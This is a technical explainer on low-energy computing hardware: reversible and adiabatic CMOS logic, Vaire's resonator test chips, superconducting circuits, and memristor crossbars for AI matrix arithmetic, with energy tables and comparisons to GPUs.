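The method takes about twice as long as an ordinary computation, and the intermediate results take up memory until the computer undoes them. In 1989 Bennett showed how to save memory by undoing parts of the computation early and repeating them when needed. To run k parts and keep only the last result, the computer runs all k forwards and k − 1 backwards. It can divide each part in the same way. With n levels of division, a program of kⁿ steps takes (2k − 1)ⁿ steps and needs room for n(k − 1) + 1 results. The table shows the options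 for a 1,024-step program.

| Division of the program | Results stored at once | Steps run | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 level of 1,024 parts | 1,024 | 2,047 | 2× |
| 2 levels of 32 parts | 63 | 3,969 | 3.9× |
| 5 levels of 4 parts | 16 | 16,807 | 16× |
| 10 levels of 2 parts | 11 | 59,049 | 58× |

Extra steps use some energy in any real circuit, so the lower rows make sense only when memory is very scarce.

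### Charging wires slowly

*Reversibility and Adiabatic Computation* points out that reversible logic does not save energy by itself. A Toffoli gate made from ordinary CMOS loses ½CV² whenever a wire changes value, like any other CMOS gate. To avoid that loss, the circuit has to charge its wires gradually, a technique called adiabatic switching.

In an ordinary circuit, the full supply voltage V lies across the transistor when charging begins. In an adiabatic circuit, the supply starts at zero and rises steadily over a time T. The wire's voltage follows closely behind, so the voltage across the transistor stays small. The current is I = CV/T, and a transistor with resistance R turns

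E = I²RT = (RC/T) × CV²

into heat. Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial (2026), in *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock*, point out that this is 2RC/T times the ordinary loss, provided that T is much longer than RC. When the supply voltage falls again, the charge flows back into the supply with the same small loss.

A real circuit also leaks while it waits. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, writes the total as

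E(T) = (RC/T) × CV² + E_fixed + P_leak × T

where P_leak is the leakage power and E_fixed is a loss that does not depend on speed. The table uses a wire with a capacitance of 1 femtofarad, a transistor resistance of 10,000 ohms, a supply of 0.8 volts and a leakage current of 0.1 nanoamps, and leaves out the fixed loss. RC is then 10 picoseconds, and ordinary switching loses 320 aJ.

| Ramp time T | Loss in the transistor | Leakage | Total | Saving |
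|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ns | 64 aJ | 0.01 aJ | 64 aJ | 5× |
| 1 ns | 6.4 aJ | 0.08 aJ | 6.5 aJ | 49× |
| 10 ns | 0.64 aJ | 0.8 aJ | 1.4 aJ | 220× |
| 100 ns | 0.06 aJ | 8 aJ | 8.1 aJ | 40× |

The total loss is lowest at about 9 nanoseconds, where the two losses are equal. Slowing the circuit further uses more energy. Cutting leakage a hundredfold would lower the minimum loss tenfold.

The fixed loss occurs when a transistor turns on while there is a voltage across it, or turns off while current is flowing through it. Either event wastes energy proportional to CV², however slowly the supply changes.

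### Why reversibility helps far above the Landauer limit

To recover the charge on a wire, a circuit has to connect the wire to the supply as the supply voltage falls. It should do this only if the wire is charged, so another signal must still indicate the wire's value. If the circuit has already discarded that information, it has to dump the charge instead of recovering it.

Thornton explains that erasing a bit in an adiabatic circuit therefore dissipates the energy of a full CV² discharge, not just k_B T ln 2. In the example above, that is 640 aJ, about 220,000 times the Landauer limit. Thornton puts typical CMOS switching energy at about a million times the limit. Reversible logic can therefore start to save energy while chips are still five or six orders of magnitude above the limit.

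### Slower clocks and more copies

Making the ramps ten times longer cuts the energy per operation tenfold, as long as leakage is small, but the circuit does a tenth as many operations per second. Ten copies restore the original throughput and together draw a tenth of the original power. With eight copies and ramps eight times longer, the energy per operation would fall to 12.5 percent of the original, compared with 25 percent for eight ordinary circuits running at a lower voltage.

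The advantage looks different if the power is fixed. With N copies running at frequency f, each operation uses energy proportional to f, so the power P is proportional to N × f². The total throughput is N × f, and therefore

throughput ∝ √(N × P)

A hundred times as many reversible circuits would perform ten times as many operations per second with the same total power. Hannah Earley's 2021 University of Cambridge thesis, *On the performance and programming of reversible molecular computers*, proves that no physical system, classical or quantum, can scale better than this. Once ordinary circuits use the least energy they can per operation, adding more of them does not increase throughput unless the total power also increases.

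### From MIT to Vaire

Saed Younis and Thomas Knight of MIT designed the first fully adiabatic CMOS circuits with memory in 1993. Knight's students, including Michael Frank, later built test chips. Fanatical Futurist (2025) reports that these chips recovered energy within the circuit but then lost it in the external power supply.

The power supply is difficult to design because it must take energy back as well as deliver it. Designers usually use a resonator, in which energy moves back and forth between an inductor (often a coil of wire) and the capacitance of the chip. The resonator's voltage serves as both the power supply and the clock. DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, counts about a dozen programmes that have made adiabatic test chips. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none led to a chip complex enough to sell.

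Vaire Computing, a start-up that Earley co-founded and where Frank now works, put the resonator on the chip itself. Its first test chip, Ice River, uses a 22-nanometre process and runs at 500 megahertz. Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* measures success by a recovery factor, the energy that drives the logic in each cycle divided by the energy lost as heat. A circuit with a factor of R recovers 1 − 1/R of that energy. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives the measured factors.

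| Case | Recovery factor | Energy recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary circuit | 1 | none |
| Ice River, adder | 1.41 | 29% |
| Ice River, array of capacitors | 1.77 | 44% |
| Ice River, as simulated | 2 | 50% |
| Tenfold saving | 10 | 90% |
| Vaire's long-term goal | about 4,000 | 99.975% |

The adder is a better test of energy recovery in computing than the capacitor array, because the array does no logic. The adder's result agrees with the report in Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* that Ice River used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip on the same computation. In May 2025, Kahn (2025) had reported Vaire's claim that its technology could halve the electricity needed for many computations.

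The published factors compare the resonator with an ordinary square-wave supply driving the same circuits. A conventional adder designed to save energy might need fewer transistors and so use less energy than that baseline. Vaire says its approach needs "slightly more silicon area" and has a lower top speed, but does not give the resonator's area.

Earley told eeNews Europe that the team deliberately kept the first chip's logic simple because it was concentrating on the resonator. The second chip is meant to be competitive in performance, power and area. FirstPrinciples reports that Vaire hopes to have a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. Vaire's website lists press coverage from 2026 but no measurements from a second chip.

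The goal of 4,000 comes from Frank's modelling. Posting online as mikepfrank, he explained that the number includes some gains from smaller transistors and that the resonator limits the saving in practice.

### Simulations with modern transistors

The newest results come from simulations. Łukowski and colleagues, at Eindhoven University of Technology, designed adiabatic gates for TSMC's 16-nanometre process. At 100 megahertz, they used less energy than their CMOS equivalents, with savings of up to 5.2-fold for an inverter and up to 4.9-fold for a circuit that multiplies two 2-bit numbers. For a circuit that compares two 4-bit numbers, the best saving was only 2.1-fold. A related study, *Evaluation of Power-Clock Waveforms for Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic* (Pyrzowski, Łukowski and Todri-Sanial, 2026), found a saving of up to 5.3-fold for an adder.

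The savings are modest because these gates are only partly reversible. The transistor that returns the charge stops conducting when the supply falls below its threshold voltage, so the last part of the charge drains away. Each gate also briefly charges the wrong output before settling, which wastes more energy.

Two assumptions in the comparison make the savings look larger than they would be in a real chip. The first is that every CMOS gate switches in every cycle. In a typical chip, only about a tenth of the transistors switch in a given cycle, while an adiabatic gate charges one of its two outputs every cycle. The adiabatic inverter's 5.2-fold saving disappears if the ordinary inverter switches in fewer than about 19 percent of cycles. Adiabatic logic is therefore best suited to circuits that are nearly always busy, such as those for matrix arithmetic.

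Second, the figures leave out the power the resonator needs to keep running. At 0.9 volts and 3 gigahertz, the Eindhoven design draws 1.3 milliwatts and can drive about 1,000 gates without much distortion, which works out to about 0.44 fJ per gate per cycle. An inverter at its best combination of speed and energy uses about 0.1 fJ per cycle. The resonator would use roughly four times as much energy as the gates, enough to cancel most or all of the saving. Its inductors would also sit outside the chip.

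### The power supply problem

DeBenedictis considers inductors the main reason earlier projects failed to scale up. In each cycle, about as much energy flows in and out of a reversible chip as an ordinary chip would burn, so the inductors must handle the ordinary chip's full power. For a 100-watt chip of one square centimetre running at 1 gigahertz, DeBenedictis placed copper inductors in a layer directly above the logic. Their resistance alone limited the energy saving to 6-fold for zigzag wires and 13-fold for spirals.

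Frank and Edwards are more optimistic. They simulated a resonator with a quality factor of about 3,000 (a resonator with a higher factor loses less energy per cycle). But they used a very simple model of the chip, and the design still needs a prototype.

DeBenedictis proposes superconducting inductors, which take up less space because they store energy in the motion of electrons instead of a magnetic field. One or two layers of these inductors would be enough for the chips that control quantum computers, which already work at about 4 kelvin. An AI accelerator such as Nvidia's Blackwell B200 would need hundreds of layers.

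The logic can be superconducting too. Thornton describes a family of gates called the adiabatic quantum-flux-parametron, which already has open-source design tools. But superconducting circuits must be kept very cold, and the energy used for cooling offsets part of the savings. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that uses about five times the minimum energy at −269 °C. Before cooling is counted, it is claimed to use a million times less energy than today's chips. Even an ideal refrigerator would multiply the bit's energy use by about 75, reducing the advantage to about 13,000-fold, and real refrigerators would reduce it further.

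### Area, design tools and cost

Most adiabatic logic carries each signal on two wires, one for the value and one for its opposite, which roughly doubles the number of transistors. The Eindhoven inverter has six transistors, compared with two in an ordinary inverter. The circuits also need several clocks, each slightly behind the last, and extra gates to keep signals in step.

Designers have had to lay out most adiabatic circuits by hand. Hänninen, Snider and Lent (2014) tried to avoid this by using standard CMOS gates with small changes. The power supply switches the gates on one after another and then off in reverse order, so the hardware itself carries out Bennett's method. In their model, this cut the switching energy about tenfold.

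Thornton's tool, RENESIS, automatically converts an ordinary circuit design into a reversible one. Its optional optimisation steps improved 15 of the 19 circuits that Thornton had not used to develop the tool, and the median circuit used an estimated 9 percent less energy than the version the tool produces by default. That removes part of the obstacle, but the estimates don't include the energy needed to generate and distribute the clock signals.

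The largest theoretical gains come from Frank and Edwards's model of future CMOS. In it, an adiabatic gate at 0.245 volts uses about 0.1 aJ per switch, or 34 times the Landauer limit. An ordinary gate uses about 400 times as much at the same voltage and 100 times as much at its best voltage. The model omits the extra circuitry that reversible designs need and the current that leaks through the transistors' gates, though Frank and Edwards suggest thicker insulation to reduce this leakage.

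These gains also require the chip to run at very low power, about a hundredth of a watt. With the transistors and voltages of 2022, the best advantage was 21-fold, at 0.18 watts per square centimetre. An adiabatic chip that draws more power runs faster but less efficiently, so its advantage is inversely proportional to the square root of the power density. If that relation holds, the advantage falls to about twofold at 18 watts per square centimetre and disappears at about 80, slightly below the roughly 86 that an H100 gives off.

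An AI chip would therefore have to spread its work over much more silicon to benefit, and silicon costs more than electricity. At the 2020 prices for training GPT-3, using ten times as many chips to save 90 percent of the electricity would have made training about nine times as expensive.

Frank replies in *Reversible Computing with Fast, Fully Static, Fully Adiabatic CMOS* (2020) that transistors keep getting cheaper and manufacturers are starting to stack them in layers. Heat limits how many layers of ordinary logic can run at once, so cooler circuits could use silicon that would otherwise sit idle. The argument about heat is sound, but the argument about price is weaker because, according to Constantin, the cost of a transistor stopped falling in 2011. Reversible chips will make economic sense for AI only if extra layers become much cheaper or electricity becomes much scarcer.

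## How memristors store numbers and multiply matrices

A memristor stores a number as an electrical resistance, and applying a voltage to it produces a current that depends on both the voltage and the stored number. An array of memristors can therefore multiply without first fetching its stored numbers from a separate memory. Fetching an 8-bit number from external DRAM takes about 40 picojoules, more than 100 times the energy an H100 uses for an 8-bit operation. Memristors reduce the energy used to move data, but they don't remove the Landauer limit.

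### Chua's missing component

"Memristor" is short for "memory resistor". The circuit theorist Leon Chua proposed the device in 1971, after noticing a gap in the list of basic electrical components. Circuit theory uses four quantities: voltage (v), current (i), charge (q, the current added up over time) and flux (φ, the voltage added up over time). Three familiar components each link two of these quantities, but none of them links flux to charge.

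| Component | Quantities it links | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| Resistor | voltage and current | dv = R di |
| Capacitor | charge and voltage | dq = C dv |
| Inductor | flux and current | dφ = L di |
| Memristor | flux and charge | dφ = M dq |

Dividing both sides of the last equation by a small interval of time gives

v = M(q) × i

This is the equation of a resistor whose resistance, M, depends on the total charge that has passed through it. When the current stops, the charge stops changing and the resistance keeps its value. In 1976 Chua and Kang described a broader class, "memristive systems", whose resistance can depend on any internal property of the device.

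### The Hewlett-Packard device

For almost forty years nobody connected Chua's equation to a working component. In 2008, Strukov, Snider and colleagues at Hewlett-Packard reported in *The missing memristor found* that a thin film of titanium dioxide between two platinum contacts matched the equation. Part of the film lacks some of its oxygen atoms. The gaps, called vacancies, carry positive charge and make that part conduct well. A voltage across the film moves the vacancies, so the conducting part grows or shrinks.

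If the film has thickness D and the conducting part has thickness w, the total resistance is

R = R_on × w/D + R_off × (1 − w/D)

In one of the team's simulations, R_on is about 100 ohms and R_off is 160 times that. With the boundary halfway across, the resistance is about 8,000 ohms. In the model, the boundary moves at a speed proportional to the current, so w depends on the total charge, as in Chua's equation.

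The effect is much stronger in thin films. At 1 volt, the vacancies in the model cross a 10-nanometre film in 10 milliseconds. The crossing time grows with the square of the thickness, so crossing a one-micrometre film would take 100 seconds. Strukov and colleagues said that their model behaves as a perfect memristor only while the boundary is inside the film. Once the boundary reaches either end, more charge no longer changes the resistance, and the device belongs to the broader class.

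### The dispute over the name

*The Missing Memristor has Not been Found* (Vongehr and Meng, 2015) argues that the Hewlett-Packard device is not the one Chua predicted. Chua reasoned by analogy with the inductor, which works through magnetism, while the Hewlett-Packard device would work in a world without magnetism. Researchers had also known since the 1960s that such films change their resistance. Strukov and colleagues had acknowledged that magnetism plays no explicit part in their device, but held that the mathematics requires only a relation between the two sums over time. *The case for rejecting the memristor as a fundamental circuit element* (Abraham, 2018) argues that neither the 1971 proposal nor the 2008 device is a fundamental component.

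Other critics objected to the physics of the model. Meuffels and Soni (2012), in *Fundamental Issues and Problems in the Realization of Memristors*, point out that vacancies spread out by themselves, as ink does in water, so the boundary would blur even with no current and the film would gradually lose its stored value. A stable memory needs an energy barrier between its states, and Chua's equation has none, because any current, however small, changes the resistance. Di Ventra and Pershin (2013), in *On the physical properties of memristive, memcapacitive, and meminductive systems*, show that random electrical noise would make the resistance of such a device wander until the stored value was lost.

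Both pairs of critics also make a weaker claim, that an ideal memristor would violate Landauer's principle. In the simplest version of the equation, a given charge shifts every state by the same amount, so different states stay different and no information is lost. The argument about energy barriers doesn't depend on this claim.

Kim, Pershin and colleagues (2019), in *An experimental proof that resistance-switching memory cells are not memristors*, connected a memory cell in series with a capacitor, applied a voltage pulse and waited for the capacitor to discharge. By then, as much charge had flowed back through the cell as had flowed in, so an ideal memristor would have returned to its starting resistance. A cell made of copper and silicon dioxide stayed at 53,000 ohms after a 0.4-volt pulse but dropped to 19,500 ohms after a 1-volt pulse. The 1-volt pulse exceeded the voltage at which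 the cell switches, but the return voltage was too weak to switch it back.

None of the devices behaved as an ideal memristor in more than 60 tests, some of them on two commercial products. Kim and colleagues conclude that no resistance-switching memory is an ideal memristor. Their experiments covered only cells in which metal atoms move. For oxide cells like Hewlett-Packard's, they relied on a detailed model of a tantalum oxide device, which also failed to behave as an ideal memristor. A 2019 paper co-authored by Chua announced a "real memristor", but *An experimental demonstration of the memristor test* (2021) lists its retraction.

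The critics are right about the ideal memristor, but computing doesn't need one. Every multiplication sends current through the memory cell, and in an ideal memristor that current would change the stored number. A real cell has a switching threshold, so a small voltage can read the number without changing it. Chua later came to call all resistance-switching memories memristors, and most engineers now use the word this way. The review *Analysis and Applications of Neuromorphic Memristors in Artificial Intelligence Computing* still credits Hewlett-Packard with validating Chua's prediction.

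### How the devices switch

Engineers usually name a memristor after its mechanism. The two most common kinds are resistive random-access memory (RRAM or ReRAM) and phase-change memory (PCM).

| Type | What sets the resistance | How a pulse changes it |
|---|---|---|
| RRAM | A thin conducting filament through an insulator | One voltage grows the filament, and usually the opposite voltage breaks it |
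| PCM | The mixture of crystal and glass in a small piece of material | Moderate heating forms crystal; melting and fast cooling leave glass |
| Magnetic memory (MRAM) | Whether two magnetic layers point the same way | A current flips one of the layers |
| Ferroelectric memory | The direction of electric polarisation in a film | A voltage flips it |

The filament in an RRAM cell consists of metal atoms or oxygen vacancies. PCM conducts well as a crystal and poorly as a glass. According to IBM Research, which builds AI chips from it, a cell can also hold a continuous range of mixtures of the two, so a single cell can store one of many values.

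In *Hardware implementation of memristor-based artificial neural networks*, Aguirre, Sebastian and colleagues (2024) report devices with about 100 distinct states, and in one case about 1,000, equivalent to 6 to 10 bits. Most of the commercial versions that Katti and colleagues survey store a single bit.

The best memristors switch with about 10 femtojoules, or 3.5 million times the Landauer limit, and use no power to hold their state. The minimum for a stable memory is far lower. Atoms in a solid vibrate roughly 10¹³ times a second, so a state that lasts ten years must withstand about 3 × 10²¹ vibrations that could flip it. That requires an energy barrier of about k_B T × ln(3 × 10²¹), or 50 k_B T, which is 70 times the Landauer limit. The energy for writing matters little when a finished model uses the same stored numbers millions of times, but it matters more in training, which changes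 them at every step.

### Multiplying with a crossbar

Most of the arithmetic in an AI model consists of multiplying a list of inputs by a matrix of the model's parameters, also called weights. A crossbar does this with a grid of horizontal and vertical wires and a memristor at each crossing:

1. Before the computation, a control circuit sets each memristor's conductance, G, to represent one weight. Conductance is the inverse of resistance, and its unit is the siemens (S).
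2. Converters turn the digital inputs into voltages and apply one to each row.
3. Each memristor passes a current equal to its conductance times the voltage on its row. This is Ohm's law, and it does the multiplication.
4. The currents from all the memristors in a column flow into the same wire and add up. This is Kirchhoff's current law, and it does the addition.
5. A converter at the end of each column turns the total current back into a digital number.

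The current in column j is therefore

I_j = Σ G_ij V_i

where the sum runs over the rows i. A grid with 256 rows and 256 columns does 65,536 multiplications at once.

Conductance can't be negative, but many weights are. The usual solution is to give each weight two memristors in adjacent columns and subtract one column's current from the other's, as *Generalised Analog LSTMs Recurrent Modules for Neural Computing* describes.

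Suppose the inputs are 3 and 2. The first output should be 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 8, and the second should be −1 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 3. If 0.1 volts represents an input of 1 and 10 microsiemens (µS) represents a weight of 1, then 1 microamp (µA) of current represents an output of 1.

| Row | Output 1, plus | Output 1, minus | Output 2, plus | Output 2, minus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 3 (0.3 V) | 20 µS | 0 | 0 | 10 µS |
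| Input 2 (0.2 V) | 10 µS | 0 | 30 µS | 0 |
| Total current | 8 µA | 0 | 6 µA | 3 µA |

Subtracting each minus column from its plus column gives 8 and 3, as required. Real memristors always conduct a little, so the zeros in the table would be small positive numbers. If both memristors in a pair have the same excess, the subtraction cancels it. But using pairs doubles the number of memristors, and *Alternative negative weight for simpler hardware implementation* notes that the subtraction circuits also need more area and power.

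Most crossbars also have a transistor next to each memristor to keep current from leaking through neighbouring cells, which can disturb reading and writing. The transistor makes each cell larger, which reduces the density that makes memristors attractive. Katti and colleagues favour a ferroelectric device that conducts mainly in one direction and so blocks most of this leakage without a transistor.

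### What the crossbar saves

The weights stay in the array, so each use of a 256 × 256 crossbar moves only 256 inputs in and 256 outputs out, which is one number moved for every 128 multiplications.

How much energy this saves depends on how often a conventional chip would reuse each weight. If a GPU fetches a weight once for 100 requests, each request's share of the 40 picojoules is 0.4 picojoules, close to the energy of one 8-bit operation on an H100. Crossbars therefore save the most when a model serves few users at a time, as in a phone or a robot. They also need enough memristors to hold the whole model. Otherwise the chip loses the saving because it has to fetch weights and write them into the array.

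### The energy for conversion

Each crossbar needs digital-to-analog converters for its inputs and analog-to-digital converters for its outputs. Suppose that reading one column takes 1 picojoule. In a column of 256 rows, that reading serves 256 multiplications, so each one bears

1 pJ / 256 = 3.9 fJ

| Rows in the column | Conversion energy per multiplication |
|---|---|
| 16 | 63 fJ |
| 64 | 16 fJ |
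| 256 | 3.9 fJ |
| 1,024 | 1.0 fJ |

An H100 uses about 710 femtojoules for an 8-bit multiplication and the addition that follows it, which is more than the table gives for even the 16-row column. But the table leaves out several things that increase the memristor circuit's energy use. The input converters need energy, although each one serves all the columns. If the circuit converts the plus and minus columns separately, the output conversion energy doubles. A layer with only 100 inputs leaves most of a 256-row column idle, which raises the conversion energy to 10 femtojoules per multiplication.

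The memristors also use energy. A memristor with conductance G, read at voltage V for a time t, turns V²Gt of energy into heat. At 10 microsiemens, 0.2 volts and 10 nanoseconds, that is 4 femtojoules, about as much as the memristor's share of the conversion energy.

Larger arrays spread each conversion over more multiplications, but they make the result harder to read accurately. The exact sum of 256 products of 8-bit numbers can need 24 bits, and an 8-bit converter keeps only the first eight and rounds off the rest. Designers can recover some accuracy by applying the inputs one bit at a time and combining the results digitally. Aguirre and colleagues list a prototype with one-bit inputs. An 8-bit input applied this way would need eight readings, which at 1 picojoule each come to 31 femtojoules per multiplication.

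### Why precision is expensive

A converter with N bits divides its voltage range into 2^N steps. One more bit halves the size of each step, so the random noise in the voltage has to halve too. The noise on a capacitor is √(k_BT/C), so halving it takes four times the capacitance. Charging the capacitor to the same voltage V takes energy CV², so the energy also quadruples.

Rounding to the nearest step causes a typical error of the step size divided by √12. If thermal noise may add an error of the same size, the minimum energy for a conversion is

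E = 12 k_B T × 4^N

For 8 bits, the noise minimum is 3.3 femtojoules, about 1/300 of the 1 picojoule assumed above. At that precision, a real converter uses most of its energy in its switching circuits. Their energy grows more slowly than the noise minimum as bits are added, so each extra bit multiplies the converter's energy by less than four. The factor approaches four at around 12 bits, where the noise minimum is close to a picojoule.

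Thermal noise also limits the accuracy of the multiplication itself. The random motion of electrons in the memristors adds a random amount of charge to each column's total. For a column with total conductance G and reading time t, the variance of this charge is 2k_BTGt, while the largest possible signal is VGt. The signal squared divided by the variance is V²Gt/(2k_BT). The column turns an energy of V²Gt into heat, so a more accurate sum needs more energy. By the same standard as for the converter, the minimum energy is 24 k_B T × 4^N per column.

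| Output precision | Minimum for the converter | Minimum for the column | Total per multiplication, 256 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 0.013 fJ | 0.025 fJ | 0.00015 fJ |
| 8 bits | 3.3 fJ | 6.5 fJ | 0.038 fJ |
| 12 bits | 830 fJ | 1,700 fJ | 9.8 fJ |
| 16 bits | 210,000 fJ | 430,000 fJ | 2,500 fJ |

Increasing precision from 8 bits to 16 raises the energy used by a digital multiplier about fourfold, but raises the minimum energy for analog multiplication by a factor of 65,536. Analog arithmetic is therefore promising for AI only because AI models tolerate low precision.

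The table's figures are also somewhat optimistic, because when a column pair adds positive and negative products, most of the products cancel but their noise doesn't. If the totals normally cover only a fifth of the possible range, keeping 8 bits of precision across that fifth takes 25 times as much energy in the memristors, or about 0.6 femtojoules per multiplication.

These minimums come from noise, and for analog arithmetic they are far higher than the Landauer limit for erasing information. Erasing a column's 8 output bits at that limit would take 2.3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, about 400,000 times less than the noise minimum for producing them.

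In principle, a crossbar could use less energy than the best possible digital chip. Ho and colleagues' efficiency ceiling for conventional CMOS, converted to 8 bits, implies about 1.7 femtojoules for a multiplication and an addition, which is well above the noise minimum. But with 1-picojoule converters and 256 rows, conversion alone takes more than twice those 1.7 femtojoules. Crossbars therefore need better converters to beat the digital limit, though they can improve greatly on today's chips without them.

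### Denser memory, in-memory arithmetic and brain-like circuits

Claims about the efficiency of memristors often mix together three different ideas, which can save energy independently of one another.

Memristors can provide *denser memory* without analog arithmetic or converters. An SRAM cell typically has six transistors and needs constant power, while a memristor can sit in the wiring layers above the logic and keep its value with the power off. A digital chip could use memristors to hold more data close to its multipliers and fetch less from DRAM. Companies already sell two-state memristors as memory chips, but Aguirre and colleagues put the market at 621 million dollars in 2020, about 0.5 percent of the market for stand-alone memory.

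In-memory arithmetic works with other kinds of memory too. Researchers have built crossbars from SRAM, and the company Mythic has built an analog processor around a 1,024 × 1,024 array of flash memory. Flash keeps its data without power but typically needs more than 10 volts and 10 microseconds to write. Memristors could have smaller cells than SRAM and be easier to write than flash. The saving from not fetching the weights is the same whichever memory the crossbar uses.

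*Brain-like circuits*, or neuromorphic circuits, often communicate in short pulses called spikes, which an artificial neuron sends only when it becomes active. This saves energy if most neurons are silent most of the time. Spiking doesn't require memristors. IBM's TrueNorth and Intel's Loihi 2, two of the best-known neuromorphic chips, are digital and use SRAM. Katti and colleagues report that spiking networks remain hard to train and program, a software problem that a better memory device would not solve. IBM's phase-change chip avoids this problem by running ordinary neural networks on 64 crossbars, each with its own converters.

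## What memristor chips have achieved

Memristor chips have run small neural networks almost as accurately as software. The most efficient do about 15 times as many operations per joule as an H100 at 8 bits. However, some published figures cover only the crossbars and their converters, and the networks are tiny by current standards.

### NeuRRAM and IBM's phase-change chip

Wan, Kubendran and colleagues (2022), in *A compute-in-memory chip based on resistive random-access memory*, describe NeuRRAM, a chip with 3 million RRAM cells in 48 crossbars. Most crossbars measure the current from each column. With many rows switched on, that current is large, so designers often use only some of the rows at a time. NeuRRAM measures a voltage instead. Its output wires carry no current to the converters, and the voltage on each one settles at an average of the inputs, weighted by conductance:

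V_j = Σ G_ij V_i / Σ G_ij

A digital circuit then multiplies the result by the sum in the denominator, which depends only on the stored weights. This lets the chip use all its rows and columns at once.

NeuRRAM correctly identified 99.0 percent of handwritten digits, 85.7 percent of small photographs in ten categories and 84.7 percent of spoken commands. It was about as accurate as software with 4-bit weights. Wan and colleagues measured these results entirely on hardware, whereas most earlier teams had simulated part of the chip.

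NeuRRAM's energy use multiplied by its delay was 1.6 to 2.3 times lower than for earlier RRAM chips. This peak figure is for a full crossbar and leaves out the energy for moving data between crossbars. In the photograph test, the network filled only 17.6 percent of the average crossbar.

NeuRRAM uses an old 130-nanometre process. An earlier version of the paper, *Edge AI without Compromise* (2021), projects that a 7-nanometre chip would use about an eighth of the energy, assuming the memristors could also work at lower voltages. Much of NeuRRAM's energy goes into switching the large transistors beside the cells. These transistors have to withstand more than 4 volts when the chip first forms the filaments.

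IBM's phase-change chip is made with a newer 14-nanometre process. Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues (2022), in *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory*, report that the chip stores 4.2 million weights, each in four memory devices. It classified 92.81 percent of the photographs correctly, compared with 93.67 percent for the same network in software.

In its fast mode, the chip does 9.76 × 10¹² operations per joule with 8-bit inputs and outputs. In its more accurate mode, which needs four readings instead of one, it does 2.48 × 10¹². All the accuracy tests used this mode. Both figures count the energy used by the crossbars and converters, but not by the digital circuits that process the results.

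Le Gallo and colleagues also measured the energy used by complete layers, which allows a fairer estimate. One layer of the photograph network has 2,016 × 224 weights, so it does about 903,000 operations per input. It used 1.51 microjoules per input, or 0.6 × 10¹² operations per joule. A larger layer from an image-captioning network reached 0.78 × 10¹². An H100's peak at 8 bits is 2.8 × 10¹² operations per joule, counting the energy used by the whole chip and its memory.

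### Newer chips

Khwa, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A mixed-precision memristor and SRAM compute-in-memory AI processor*, combined memristor crossbars, in-memory circuits based on SRAM, and small digital units on one chip. Each part of a network runs on the circuits that suit its sensitivity to errors. The processor did 40.9 × 10¹² operations per joule on a small image classifier and 28.6 × 10¹² on a larger one, and lost less than 0.45 percent in accuracy on both. It is unclear whether the energy figures cover the entire chip.

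*SK hynix and TetraMem collaborate on experimental chip to bolster energy efficiency*, from Tom's Hardware, describes a 65-nanometre chip with ten processing units. Each memristor accurately holds only slightly more than 2 bits. A second group of memristors corrects the errors of the first, which gives about 4 bits per weight. The chip ran a 36,000-parameter network with 80.36 percent accuracy, the same as 4-bit software.

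The table compares these chips with the accelerators discussed earlier.

| Chip | Precision | Operations per joule (10¹²) | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, fast mode | 8-bit inputs, weights of 4 bits at most | 9.8 | Crossbars and converters |
| IBM, accurate mode | 8-bit inputs, 3- to 4-bit weights | 2.5 | Crossbars and converters |
| IBM, complete layers | 8-bit inputs, 3- to 4-bit weights | 0.6 to 0.8 | Crossbars, converters and digital circuits |
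| Khwa and colleagues | Mixed | 29 to 41 | Unclear |
| SK hynix and partners | 8-bit inputs, 4-bit weights | 12 to 21 | Peak, with the total for the chip undisclosed |
| H100 | 8-bit | 2.8 | Whole chip, at peak |
| Rubin | 8-bit | 7.6 to 9.7 | Whole chip, at peak |
| Rubin | 4-bit | 15 to 19 | Whole chip, at peak |

Khwa and colleagues' processor is 3 to 5 times as efficient as Rubin at 8 bits and about twice as efficient at 4 bits. The SK hynix chip roughly equals Rubin at 4 bits. Its developers claim it is ten times as efficient as Nvidia's A100, but the A100 dates from 2020. Tom's Hardware points out that the test left four of the chip's ten processing units idle, and that the developers have not shown whether all ten can run together.

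These comparisons are unfair to memristors because the memristor chips use older manufacturing processes and because GPUs reach their peak efficiency only when they use each weight many times after fetching it. A GPU that fetched every 8-bit weight from DRAM for a single multiplication would do only about 0.05 × 10¹² operations per joule. Even IBM's figures for complete layers are 12 to 16 times higher.

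A network of 4 million weights fits easily in the on-chip memory (SRAM) of an ordinary processor, so that processor, like a memristor chip, doesn't need to fetch weights from DRAM. Memristors would have a clear advantage only if they held models too large for SRAM, and the memristor chips built so far are much too small for that.

### High precision from 3-bit cells

Researchers at Peking University have shown that inaccurate memristors can produce very accurate answers. Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips*, solved equations of the form Ax = b, where A is a known matrix, b is a known list of numbers and x is the unknown. Their RRAM cells store only 3 bits each. The method repeats three steps:

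1. An analog circuit finds a rough solution in about 120 nanoseconds.
2. Other crossbars multiply this solution by A with high precision, and a controller subtracts the result from b to find the remaining error.
3. The analog circuit solves the equation again for this error, and the controller adds the correction to the solution.

For the second step, the researchers split each number in the matrix into 3-bit slices and stored the slices in separate crossbars. Each cycle added about 3 bits of precision, so the solution reached 24 bits after nine or ten cycles. The largest matrix they inverted was 16 × 16.

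The precision requires many more operations. Solving one equation with a 4 × 4 matrix of 12-bit numbers took 288 crossbar multiplications over three cycles.

Zuo and colleagues estimate that the approach could offer 1,000 times the throughput and 100 times the energy efficiency of digital processors, assuming larger arrays and faster circuits than they built. With the circuit speeds they measured, they project 3 to 5 times the efficiency of digital processors for 128 × 128 matrices. The throughput estimate is relative to a single core of an H100, which has thousands of cores.

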